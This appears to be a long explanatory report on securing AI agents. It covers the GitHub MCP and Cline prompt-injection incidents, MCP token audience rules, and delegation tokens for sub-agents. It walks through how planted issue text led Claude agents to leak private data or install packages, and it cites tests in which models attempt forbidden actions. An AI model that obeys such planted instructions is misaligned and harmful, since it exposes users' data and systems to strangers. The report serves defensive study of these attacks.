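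Users can also remove the agent's means of sending information out. GitHub's server can offer an agent only selected tools, and this user's request needed only those for reading files and issues. Without a tool for writing to GitHub, Claude could not have published the salary there. This restriction doesn't help an agent whose job includes opening pull requests. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) distinguishes between deciding which tools an agent may use and deciding whether a particular call is acceptable given its contents. Many agents get only the first kind of check.

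In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning its MCP server's tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. Such a scanner can recognise a token but not private details such as a salary or a plan to emigrate, which look like any other text.

### Who wrote the pull request

Claude used the user's token, so the pull request came from the user's account. It would have looked to a visitor as though the user had chosen to publish their own salary.

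GitHub can also show when an app acts for a user. If a GitHub App posts a comment this way, the site displays the user's picture with the app's badge on it, and the audit log names the user but records that the request used an app's token. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), the company's own Copilot coding agent appears as the author of each commit (a saved set of changes), with the person who gave it the task as co-author. The commit also links to a log of the agent's session. If Claude had worked this way, the leak would still have happened, but the user could have followed the link from the leaked text back to the stranger's issue.

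Many other coding agents submit work under a developer's account. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, examined a dataset with 33,580 pull requests from five agents. Copilot and Devin opened theirs from dedicated bot accounts, but Claude Code used developers' accounts. The dataset's creators could recognise Claude Code's pull requests only by a line that the tool adds to its commits and that developers can remove. Of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human work, at least 5% disclosed an agent's help. The real share is probably higher, since this figure counts only disclosed help.

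Researchers who want to count agents' work therefore can't rely on account names alone. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) combines account names with text that particular tools leave behind, and identifies about 2.8 million pull requests by agents. Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agent pull requests come from the accounts of people who regularly work on the same project. So comparing "agents" with "humans" partly means comparing the same developers with and without an agent.

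Ghaleb also trained software to recognise agents by their style after removing the lines in which they identify themselves. It distinguished agents' pull requests from people's with an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. It relied almost entirely on the descriptions and commit messages rather than the code. The method is accurate enough to estimate how much work agents do, but not to settle who wrote one disputed change, especially since anyone can rewrite a description. In an example from *Agent or Human?* (2026), the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI only for autocompletion, and the available evidence could not show who was right.

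Authorship also affects human review, because many projects require a second person to approve a change. If Maria asks Copilot for a pull request, GitHub lets her approve it but doesn't count her approval towards the required number. The rule works only if GitHub can identify her as the requester.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, since added and off by default, that lets Copilot's own approval count toward the requirement. A project that requires one approval and turns this on could accept a change that no second person has read. In Invariant's demonstration, approval by a person or by Copilot would have come too late, because the text was public before either could review it.

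### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in a code editor or download as a command-line version from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The two main accounts of its compromise are *Clinejection* (2026), by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, and Cline's *Post-mortem*. They agree on how the attack worked.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent to give new issues a first response. It ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs called *workflows*. Whenever anyone on GitHub opened an issue, a workflow started Claude, put the issue's title into its prompt and let it run commands on a temporary machine. Khan tested this setup on a copy of the repository with Claude Opus 4.5. He wrote a title that presented installing a package as a routine step, and Claude installed the package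 in every attempt. The package contained Khan's code, which ran before Claude could inspect it.

The workflow could read the GitHub repository and edit issues, but not change Cline's code. The only important secret it held directly was a key for Anthropic's API. A different workflow, which released a test version of Cline every night, held the credentials for publishing Cline.

The two workflows shared a *cache*, a store of software components that jobs can reuse instead of downloading them again. An attacker who could run commands in the issue-sorting workflow could push the genuine components out of the cache and put altered ones in their place. That night, the release workflow would load the altered components and run the attacker's code, which could then access the publishing credentials. This second half of the attack didn't involve a language model. GitHub gave every workflow on a repository's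 main branch access to the same cache, whether or not the workflow needed it, so Cline's maintainers never had to decide whether the issue-sorting agent should have access.

Anyone who stole the credentials for publishing Cline's test versions could also publish its regular releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX tie a token to the publisher, not to one product. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for its test versions and regular releases.

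Khan notes that the security company Aikido had already described this kind of misconfiguration publicly. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) later examined 1,033 AI-assisted components for such workflows and described a second route. If a later script uses an agent's answer, an attacker who influences that answer can influence what the script does, even if the agent has no dangerous tools. Removing Cline's command tool would have blocked Khan's attack, but a project that passes an agent's output to a script also needs to check that output.

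### The wrong token

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw to Cline privately |
| 28 January | An unknown user opens an issue in Cline's repository with a planted instruction in the title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly releases fail in a way that suggests a tampered cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
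| 10 February | Someone tells Khan anonymously that they hold working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes Cline 2.3.0 on npm with a stolen token |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later |

Khan followed up on his report three times before going public and received only a ticket number that appeared to be automated. Cline later called its own response time unacceptable.

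When Cline finally replaced its credentials on 9 February, it succeeded for both editor marketplaces, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked the organisation's token page on npm, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked. Khan forwarded the anonymous warning the next day, but Cline still believed the job was finished. Trying to use the old token would have revealed the mistake immediately. Cline now requires a check of the credential itself, such as a test that it no longer works.

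Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script. The script installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the version was the latest release for about eight hours, during which people and programs downloaded it roughly 4,000 times.

Automated build systems also download packages, often repeatedly, so the 4,000 downloads don't correspond to 4,000 people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a report that puts Cline's usual traffic at about 90,000 downloads a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours, so the count looks like normal traffic. Nobody has published how many users ended up with OpenClaw, but some clearly did, because Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day (The Hacker News, 2026).

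OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, rates the severity as low. Cline's reason is that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nobody accessed users' data. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent because it has broad access to the computer and keeps running after the user removes Cline. He also cites a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the script installed the latest version, which by 17 February should have included the fix. A low rating is fair for what this release did, but it doesn't reflect the risk from the stolen token, which the attacker could just as easily have used to publish software that stole passwords.

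The thief's identity is unknown. Michael Bargury recovered the planted issue, which was no longer on GitHub, from a public archive of GitHub activity. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Bargury traces it to an account called "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the first i. Khan had been testing his attack in a public copy of Cline's repository, and Bargury thinks the account's owner found the attack there, 12 days before Khan published. Khan says the account isn't his and that he never tested on Cline's real repository.

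Bargury believes the same person published version 2.3.0, probably as a demonstration, since the account had also tested a repository that New Relic had set up for bug hunters. Khan presumes that whoever published 2.3.0 exploited the same flaw, but neither has direct proof. If Bargury is right about the January issue, Khan's article did not give the attacker the idea, and Cline had almost four weeks after the private report to prevent the theft.

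### When narrow permissions are not enough

A token limited to one repository would have prevented Invariant's leak. Cline had already limited the issue-sorting workflow's permissions, and the limits worked, since nobody changed Cline's source code. A stricter GitHub token would not have stopped the attacker, who needed only the ability to run commands and write to the cache.

Khan recommended that Cline take away the agent's ability to run arbitrary commands, which it didn't need for sorting issues. He also advised Cline to stop using the cache in any workflow that holds publishing credentials, since building a release from scratch takes only a few extra minutes. His third recommendation was to publish test versions as a separate package with separate credentials. Cline removed the agent altogether and stopped using the cache for releases.

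GitHub has since closed this route for other projects. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that workflows that outsiders can start may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. Outsiders could start Cline's issue-sorting workflow, so under this rule an attacker could no longer use it to leave altered components in the cache for the nightly release. Like Railway's delayed deletions, this change by the platform protects many customers who didn't know they were at risk.

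Human review can also block an agent's route to more powerful credentials, if it comes at the right point. GitHub treats Copilot as an outside contributor, so workflows wait for a person's approval after Copilot changes code. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes an option, added in March 2026, that lets administrators skip this step to save time. The attack on Cline began with an issue and involved no code change for anyone to review. Cline required a maintainer's approval for its regular releases, but that rule applied to its GitHub workflows, and the thief avoided it by sending the package straight to npm.

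### Publishing from one workflow

npm had offered *trusted publishing*, a safer way to release packages, since July 2025. A project names the workflow that may release a package, and npm accepts a short-lived credential created for that workflow's run. If Cline had allowed only this method, it would not have had the long-lived npm token that was stolen in January, left unrevoked in February and used a week later.

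Setting up trusted publishing does not by itself block a stolen token. According to npm's documentation, ordinary tokens continue to work until the owner selects a setting that disallows them. GitHub, which owns npm, was less precise in its announcement (2025), which described npm as accepting releases only from the authorised workflow. Likhith reports that Cline's earlier releases had come through trusted publishing, whereas 2.3.0 came from the company's user account. Cline says it moved to trusted publishing exclusively after the incident, but npm accepted the old token in either case.

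The unusual way version 2.3.0 was published made it easy to detect. It lacked the signed record that npm creates for trusted releases to show where and how a package was built. The monitoring service of Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged it 14 minutes after publication, but users could still download it from npm for most of the day.

An attack on TanStack, a collection of web development packages, showed how trusted publishing can fail, and it did not require an AI agent. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. NIST's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026) records that npm received a valid credential from the project's authorised, unmodified workflow. The attacker had tampered with the cache and then copied the short-lived credential from the memory of the machine running the workflow. npm had promised in its documentation that such credentials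 "cannot be extracted or reused".

An attacker running code in Cline's nightly workflow could have done the same if that workflow had been the authorised one. Trusted publishing would still have been safer, because the attacker could not have saved a token and would have had to publish while the workflow was running.

npm now offers a further check called *staged publishing*, in which a maintainer approves each release with a second authentication factor before anyone can install it. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining it with trusted publishing and allowing the workflow only to submit releases for approval. At TanStack, a maintainer would then have received 84 unexpected releases and would presumably have refused them. A single altered release that arrived on schedule, in the middle of a normal night, would be much easier to approve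 by mistake.

### Did anyone ask for this?

In the SC Media commentary *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale argues that tools "validate credentials, not the intent of the person". Better identity systems can establish who is making a request, but not whether anybody wanted it.

Invariant's demonstration supports him. Even if the user had given Claude an ideal delegation token, one that identified both Claude and the user it was acting for, GitHub would still have released the private files, because the user was entitled to them. Surapani and colleagues describe the same limit in a hypothetical case where an email about invoices triggers a payment. The payment service can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that the email caused the request.

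Kale's argument applies to only part of the Cline case. The issue-sorting agent followed a stranger's instructions under its own valid identity. But npm accepted version 2.3.0 from a thief as if it came from Cline, and a stricter identity check would have prevented that.

To check intent, Kale proposes that the software around the model sign a record of the user's request and the operation it requires. Each tool would compare that operation with the one the model calls. In Invariant's demonstration, the software could have recorded "read issues" before any outside text reached Claude, and GitHub's tools would then have rejected calls to open private files or create a pull request.

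This works less well for broader requests. If the user had asked Claude to fix whatever the issues described, Claude would have needed permission to read files and open pull requests, so a check on the type of operation would have allowed the leak. Kale also suggests that an agent prepare an important action as a draft and carry it out only after a separate check. But a draft caused by planted text will pass if the check confirms only that the draft is recent and belongs to the current session. To catch it, the check needs a person or a rule about the draft's contents.

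Narrow permissions avoid the need to work out what the user meant. A token that covers only the Pac-Man repository keeps Claude out of the private ones whether the request comes from the user, a stranger's issue or a mistake by the model. But narrow permissions don't prevent an agent from misusing the access it still has. A support agent that needs to issue refunds can still send one to the wrong person, so *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* also calls for checking the amount and destination of each call.

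## MCP authorization: checking which server a token was issued for

Limiting what a token permits doesn't help much if services it wasn't meant for accept it. A company often has one login system, and all its internal services trust the tokens it issues. A token that Maria's assistant obtained for the customer database might then also open her calendar, and anyone who breaks into the database server can try the token on the calendar.

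A token's *audience* is the service it is meant for. The first MCP release had no rules about tokens. MCP added explicit audience rules in June 2025, when companies such as Asana were already running MCP servers for their customers.

### A database token at the calendar server

Suppose Maria's company runs two MCP servers, one for the customer database and one for calendars. Both trust the company's authorization server. Maria's assistant asks for a token to read the database and receives one with these contents:

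```
issuer=company-login  user=maria  scope=read  audience=database-server  expires=15:00
```

The assistant sends the token to the database server, as it should. An intruder on that server copies the token and presents it to the calendar server at 14:30. The calendar server confirms that the company's login system issued the token, that it hasn't expired and that it permits reading. If the server checks nothing else, it returns Maria's appointments. It would refuse if it also checked the token's audience, which names the database server.

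The scope didn't show which server the token was for, because both servers use the word "read". *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707; Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) points out that a scope typically describes the kind of access and not where the client will use it. The standard lets a client requesting a token put the address of the service it wants to reach in a field called `resource`. The authorization server can then restrict the token to that service.

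In one example from Campbell and colleagues, a client gets a person's approval to use their calendar and contacts in a single step. It then requests a token for the calendar alone, and later uses its refresh token to get another that works only for the contacts. A client may also request one token for both, but Campbell and colleagues discourage this because either service could use the token to access the other. Every scope would also apply at both services, so a client that needed to change the calendar but only read the contacts could end up able to change both.

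An audience check limits where a stolen token works, but the intruder can still use Maria's token to read the database until 15:00. The check would not have stopped the Drift thief either, because the thief used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce.

### Forwarded tokens

An MCP server often fetches its data from another service. Suppose the calendar server gets Maria's appointments from a separate calendar service. A developer in a hurry might have the server pass that service whatever token the assistant sends. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this *token passthrough*.

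The calendar service identifies the caller from the token, so it logs the assistant, even though the MCP server made the request. If the MCP server had used its own token, the log would name the MCP server:

```
forwarded token:  client=maria-assistant  user=maria  READ appointments
separate token:   client=calendar-server  user=maria  READ appointments
```

If a fault in the MCP server makes it fetch the wrong records, the log entry for the forwarded token points an investigator to the wrong program. The MCP server's own log may not correct the mistake, because some tokens are strings that only the issuer can interpret, and the server may be unable to identify which client sent one.

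A token may also go unchecked if the calendar service relies on the MCP server to validate it and the server only forwards it. Someone with a stolen token could then use the MCP server to extract data.

MCP's rules forbid passthrough and require two separate tokens. The assistant presents a token issued for the MCP server, which checks it. The MCP server then presents its own token to the calendar service. The calendar service's log therefore correctly shows the MCP server as the caller, but it omits the assistant. Tracing the request back to the assistant depends on the MCP server's records, unless the second token is a delegation token that names both the server and the assistant.

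### One approval shared by many clients

To get its own token, the MCP server has to become a client of the other service, which can create a different weakness. Suppose an MCP server gives AI applications access to an outside storage service. The server registered with the storage service once and uses the same client ID there for every application. Each application registers with the MCP server automatically, through *dynamic client registration*, and gets its own client ID from the server.

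When Maria connects her assistant, the storage service asks whether the MCP server may use her files. She agrees, and the service stores a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker then registers an application with the MCP server, gives a return address that the attacker controls, and sends Maria a link that starts a login for the new application. If she clicks it, this happens:

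1. The MCP server sends her browser to the storage service under its usual client ID.
2. The storage service finds the cookie, recognises a client that Maria has approved, and skips the question.
3. The MCP server sends an authorization code, which an application can exchange for a token, to the attacker's return address.
4. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can reach Maria's files through the MCP server.

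The MCP server has become a confused deputy, because it uses the access Maria gave it for someone she never approved. An audience check would not catch this, since the attacker has a genuine token for the MCP server. The storage service can't catch it either, because it receives the same client ID both times. Only the MCP server can detect that the request comes from a new application.

MCP therefore requires the server to get Maria's consent for each application. The server must keep a list of the applications she has approved and check it before sending her browser to the storage service. If the application isn't on the list, the server must show her the application's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the result. Maria could then refuse, but she might still approve by mistake, especially if the attacker had registered the application under a familiar name.

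Developers can also get this check wrong by having the server record Maria's approval in its own cookie without identifying the application she approved. The next application would then inherit her approval, which was the original problem.

### From no rules to audience checks

In November 2024 the Model Context Protocol left authentication and authorization out of its core specification. Clients and servers could agree on their own methods.

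The March 2025 revision of MCP added optional authorization rules based on OAuth 2.1. In the main example from the Model Context Protocol (2025), the MCP server was also the authorization server, so it logged users in and issued the tokens it later accepted. The rules required servers to validate tokens, but they did not include the `resource` field or explicitly require a server to check that a token was issued for it (an audience check).

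The March rules also described how an MCP server could act as a client of an outside authorization server, and they recommended dynamic client registration. They listed several precautions for this arrangement but did not include separate consent for each client, so a developer could have followed the specification closely and still built a server open to the attack on Maria's files.

The next revision, which Parecki (2025) summarised on 18 June 2025, moved logins and token issuing to a dedicated authorization server. This suited companies that already had a login system, but it made the audience check more important. A server that issues its own tokens can recognise them, but when one authorization server issues tokens for twenty MCP servers, each server has to check which tokens are meant for it.

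The June revision required clients to name the target server under RFC 8707. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) gives the purpose as "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens". A malicious server still receives any token a client sends it, but if the authorization server has restricted the token's audience, the token should not work anywhere else. The same revision required servers to check the audience, banned token passthrough and introduced the consent rule for servers that act as clients of other services.

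The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 revision recommended a replacement for dynamic registration (*Key Changes*, 2025). Under the new method, a client's ID is a web address where the client publishes a description of itself. The 28 July 2026 revision, which also removed sessions, deprecated dynamic registration. But clients may still use it with older authorization servers, so the attack on Maria's files remains possible where an MCP server supports dynamic registration and doesn't ask for consent properly.

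The July revision also deals with confusion over who issued a token. An attacker who runs one authorization server may try to get a client to send it a code or token from a legitimate one. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if an authorization server includes its name in its response, the client must check that this is the server it meant to use. Clients must also store their own credentials separately for each authorization server and never send them to a different one.

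### Required and recommended

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes all of this optional. Servers reached over the web "should" follow the rules if they support authorization. Servers that exchange messages directly with a client on the same machine should instead take credentials from their environment, where an agent may be able to read them, as happened with PocketOS's token. Most existing servers may fall outside the rules, because few used OAuth in the analysis that *Agent Authenticator* cites.

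For those that do follow the rules, the main requirements and recommendations are:

| Party | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Name the target server when requesting a token, and send that server only tokens from its own authorization server | Request only the scopes it needs |
| MCP server | Check that each token was issued for it, refuse all others and never forward a client's token | Tell the client which scopes a request needs |
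| Authorization server | Implement OAuth 2.1 securely | Restrict the token to the server the client named, issue short-lived tokens and include its own name in responses |

The weak point is the authorization server, because RFC 8707 recommends but does not require that it restrict the token to the server the client named. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the protection works only if the authorization server supports it. Clients must send the `resource` field either way, partly to encourage adoption.

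McGuinness and Hanson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, show how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose Maria's assistant discovers a new server run by an attacker. The server names her company's real login system as its authorization server. The assistant requests a token and correctly names the attacker's server in the `resource` field, but the login system is old and ignores the field. It asks Maria to approve ordinary-looking scopes and issues a token. The assistant sends this token to the attacker, who can use it at any of the company's services that trust the login system and check only scopes.

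The July 2026 check on the issuer would not stop this, because the legitimate login system issued the token. The company's own MCP servers would be safe if they enforced the audience rule strictly. But some authorization servers issue tokens with a broad audience, such as a name for all of a company's services, which can pass the check at many servers. If the tokens have no audience, a strict server would have to refuse legitimate users too, unless it had another way to confirm that a token was meant for it. Its developers would therefore have a strong incentive to weaken the check.

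In a March 2026 draft, McGuinness and Hanson propose that the authorization server report which services a new token works for, so that the client can check before sending it anywhere. MCP's July rules do not require this confirmation. The proposal would also depend on authorization servers adding a new feature, a difficulty RFC 8707 already faces.

### Asana's exposure of customer data

Asana makes software for managing projects. On 1 May 2025 it released an MCP server that let customers query and update their tasks through AI assistants. On 4 June it discovered that the server might have shown customers one another's data, and took it offline.

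Asana's notice to customers, which the security company UpGuard (2025) quotes, attributed the exposure to a "bug in our code" and said no hack was involved. Asana told BleepingComputer that the bug affected roughly 1,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana had more than 130,000 paying customers. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's data, but Asana asked customers to look for such data and delete it.

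Asana's status notices, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the shutdown as "maintenance". On 16 June, 12 days after the discovery, Asana notified the customers who might be affected. The server came back online the next day.

Asana offered a fuller report to customers on request, but its notice did not explain the bug. TechRadar reports that each user's access scope limited the exposure, but this doesn't explain the bug either, because a user's permissions should not have included another company's projects.

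An audience check would probably not have prevented the exposure. Asana's customers all used the same MCP server, so every customer's token would have had the same audience. The server could have confirmed that each token was issued for it and still returned the wrong company's tasks. It also needed to check that each record belonged to an organisation the user could access.

A token's audience can separate customers if each customer has its own address on the server. Campbell and colleagues recommend this for services that host many customers, because a token issued for one customer's address is then invalid at another's. Asana's current server uses a single address for all customers. Separate addresses would not have helped if the server accepted the right token and then fetched the wrong record.

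Asana has since released a second version of the server. Asana's *[New] V2 MCP server now generally available!* lists authorizations limited to a workspace among the improvements. This may reduce the risk of mixing up customers, though the announcement doesn't connect the change to the 2025 bug. Administrators on some plans can now also block individual AI applications. In the first version, a single app called "Asana MCP" represented all of them, so administrators had to allow all or none.

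Asana also keeps MCP tokens separate from tokens for its standard API, to limit the damage if a token leaks. An audience restriction suits this separation because the two kinds of token are for different services.

### What the audience leaves out

A token's audience identifies a server, but one server may offer many tools. Maria's database token has the same audience whether the assistant looks up record 4471 or deletes it. The token allows the lookup but not the deletion only if its scope is narrow enough. When an MCP server refuses a call, it can list the scopes the call needs, and the assistant can then ask Maria for more permission.

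The token's audience also doesn't show which agent is calling. Since July 2026, clients should identify themselves on every request. This self-reported information is useful for finding faults, but it is no better as proof than the user agent text in the Drift case.

An audience check also cannot show whose instruction the agent is following. In the Pac-Man demonstration, Claude sent GitHub a token issued for GitHub, so the token would have passed the check.

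The problem grows when agents delegate tasks to one another. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) rate MCP's rules as only a partial defence against replayed tokens, and note that the rules provide no way to narrow an agent's authority with each delegation. Maria's assistant could hand its database token to a sub-agent, and the database server's audience check would succeed whichever of them was calling.

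## Delegation tests: how much a hijacked sub-agent can reach

Suppose Maria asks her assistant whether customer record 4471 duplicates another record, and the assistant starts a sub-agent to compare them. The sub-agent is another running language model with its own instructions and tools. It has only the information about Maria's request that the assistant passes on. It will also read notes that customers wrote, which may well contain a planted instruction.

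The sub-agent needs a credential to open the record, and the easiest one to give it is the assistant's own token. If that token also permits deletion, the sub-agent and anyone who copies the token from it can delete every record the assistant could, until the token expires.

The assistant could instead get a new token for this job, one that permits reading but not deletion, expires after five minutes and works only with a private key the sub-agent holds. A planted instruction to delete the record would then fail at the database, and a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. Security engineers call this narrowing of authority *attenuation*.

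Without attenuation, limits tend to disappear because each agent summarises the task for the next. In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, the user asks only for a summary of invoices. The main agent passes a planted payment request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning the read-only limit, and the sub-agent pays. A read-only token would have enforced the limit no matter what the main agent left out.

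An agent can get a narrower token from the authorization server. It can also use a *macaroon*, a token whose holder can add restrictions but not remove them.

### The current actor and earlier ones

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, also known as RFC 8693, defines how to request such a token. The assistant sends the authorization server one token that represents Maria and another that represents itself. If the server agrees, it returns a combined token in which `sub` (subject) names Maria and `act` (actor) names the assistant:

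```
{ "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" },
  "scope": "read delete" }
```

A second exchange produces a token for the sub-agent. The new actor goes on the outside and the earlier one moves inside:

```
{ "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "lookup-agent",
           "act": { "sub": "assistant" } },
  "scope": "read" }
```

The assistant should make the second request itself. In the specification's example of a chain, the service that receives a token exchanges it for the next one. If Maria's sub-agent did that, it would receive the assistant's broader token before exchanging it. A hijacked sub-agent could then skip the exchange and use the broader token at the database.

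Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are "informational only". The database must use only the token's main fields and the current actor, here the lookup agent, to determine whether to allow a call. The assistant's name stays in the token as a record that may help an investigator later.

This causes a problem if someone discovers at 14:10 that the assistant has been compromised. The sub-agent's token is still valid, and the database isn't supposed to consider the assistant. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes rechecking the condition of the relevant agents in the chain at every request, so that the sub-agent may temporarily lose some of the authority it received. The paper supports this proposal with worked examples but no measurements.

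Revoking the assistant's token may not help either. Under RFC 8693, an exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so the new token keeps working after the old one is revoked unless the developers add a link. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents, where sub-agents keep running unnoticed after an operator shuts down the agent supervising them.

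The standard also allows a delegated token to carry less authority than the original, but does not require it. In its example of delegation, the new token has the same scope as the original and expires almost an hour after it. Recording a delegation chain does not reduce the authority passed along it (Muruaga, 2026, *Bounded Agents*).

Two drafts try to make the records more consistent. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check an actor chain across several exchanges, because RFC 8693 has no common rules for this. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes one way to represent the actor in several kinds of token. Better records would help with attribution, but they would not reduce what a sub-agent can do.

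### Assuming that the attacker controls the model

In *Delegation Without Trust*, published on 31 August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi argue that a system is not secure if its security depends on the model not being hijacked. They ask how much damage an agent can do once an attacker controls everything its model writes. Even then, they say, the agent must not be able to exceed the authority it was explicitly given or use a stolen credential from another program, and it must leave a record that shows who did what.

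Models often attempt unauthorised actions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* cites tests of 27 models in which planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. Cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the most capable ones.

Dantuluri and Sundi consider four threats. The first two are confused deputies and the theft and replay of tokens. The third is *privilege escalation*, in which planted text gets an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need. The fourth is a *compromised sub-agent*, which an attacker takes over and which has more authority than its task requires.

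From these they derive eight requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning | Threats it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable authority | Cryptographic evidence connects each agent's authority to a person's grant | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent |
| Narrowing | A handover can reduce authority but never increase it | Confused deputy, escalation, compromised sub-agent |
| Binding | A token works only for the program that received it | Token theft |
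| Short lifetime | Tokens expire soon after issue | Token theft, escalation |
| Key rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Token theft |
| Revocation | A cancellation promptly reaches every point that checks tokens | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log connects each privileged action to a chain of delegation | All four, after the event |
| Checks outside the model | Separate software decides whether to allow an action | All four |

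They consider the last requirement the most important. If the model decides whether an action is allowed, an attacker who controls the model can allow it. None of the nine standards and token formats they compared met all eight requirements on its own.

### What four frameworks do by default

Dantuluri and Sundi then looked at three popular agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and at MCP's authorization rules. They ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the language model. The script was a reasonable substitute because they wanted to know what the framework does with a forbidden call, not how often a model makes one. They inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and judged MCP from its July 2026 specification.

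| System | Method | Default protection against the four threats |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code | None |
| MCP, July 2026 rules | Read the specification | Partial against token theft, none against the other three |

The three frameworks let a hijacked agent's calls through unless the developer has added a check. None is advertised as an authorization system, so this is a gap for developers to fill rather than a bug.

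*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph and the related framework LangChain. By default, both check that the requested tool exists and usually that the inputs have the right format, but not whether the agent may use those values. In a demonstration, LangChain ran a call that redirected a simulated shop's payouts to an attacker's account. Developers can require a person to approve such calls, but they have to set this up themselves.

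The ratings for MCP are less reliable. Dantuluri and Sundi credit it with short-lived tokens by default, though its rules only recommend them. Their two tables are also inconsistent. One gives MCP partial credit for key rotation and revocation and none for audit, while the other does the reverse. Both tables, however, list MCP as lacking narrowing, which matters most for sub-agents.

### A broker between the agents and their tools

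To meet the requirements, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a *broker*, a program that issues tokens and checks every tool call. In Maria's case it would work like this:

1. Maria logs in, and the assistant receives a token that traces back to her login.
2. The assistant asks the broker for a token for the sub-agent. The new token permits only the reading of the records involved, expires soon and names the sub-agent as its only valid user.
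3. The sub-agent sends its tool call and token to the broker. The broker verifies the signature and the caller's identity, and checks that nobody has revoked the token and that the call is within its limits.
4. The broker allows or refuses the call, and logs the chain from Maria to the sub-agent.

The language model has no part in the decision. The whole broker is about 160 lines of Python.

For comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi built a simple system that gave every agent the same broad bearer token and let the model decide what was allowed. All four attacks succeeded against this system, while the broker blocked them all. The comparison system was bound to fail because it had none of the eight protections.

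The main experiment measured how much a compromised sub-agent could reach in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios. The simulated environment offered 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and something to use it on. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 in every scenario with the shared bearer token, but only the actions its task required, an average of 1.5, with the broker.

The size of this reduction means little, because Dantuluri and Sundi chose the size of the environment. With 100 possible actions, the same tasks would have produced a drop from 100 to 1.5. They acknowledge this and emphasise that, with the broker, the sub-agent's reach does not grow when the environment does. That is a real advantage for a company that keeps adding tools.

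But the average of 1.5 comes from very small tasks. A sub-agent that tidies up a customer database might need access to thousands of records. Someone also has to choose the limits at each handover. A hijacked assistant can request that the broker give the sub-agent all of the assistant's own permissions, and the broker has no basis for refusing.

The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, which were random or altered. Any system that checks signatures properly should do the same, so this result mostly shows that the code has no obvious hole. A more demanding test used 11 deliberate attacks, all of which failed. They included removing a restriction from a token, delegating a token that belonged to another agent, and using a token after its parent had been revoked.

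Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a new token took about 5.4. A broker on a separate server would add a network delay much longer than either, but usually still short compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product called LLM Shield. Their paper presents LLM Shield as a production version of the same principles, but they tested a separate prototype, so the results don't measure the product. Other researchers can't rerun the experiments because the prototype's code hasn't been released. Dantuluri and Sundi also haven't yet tested the broker with a live model or built it into any of the frameworks.

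### Where to put the check

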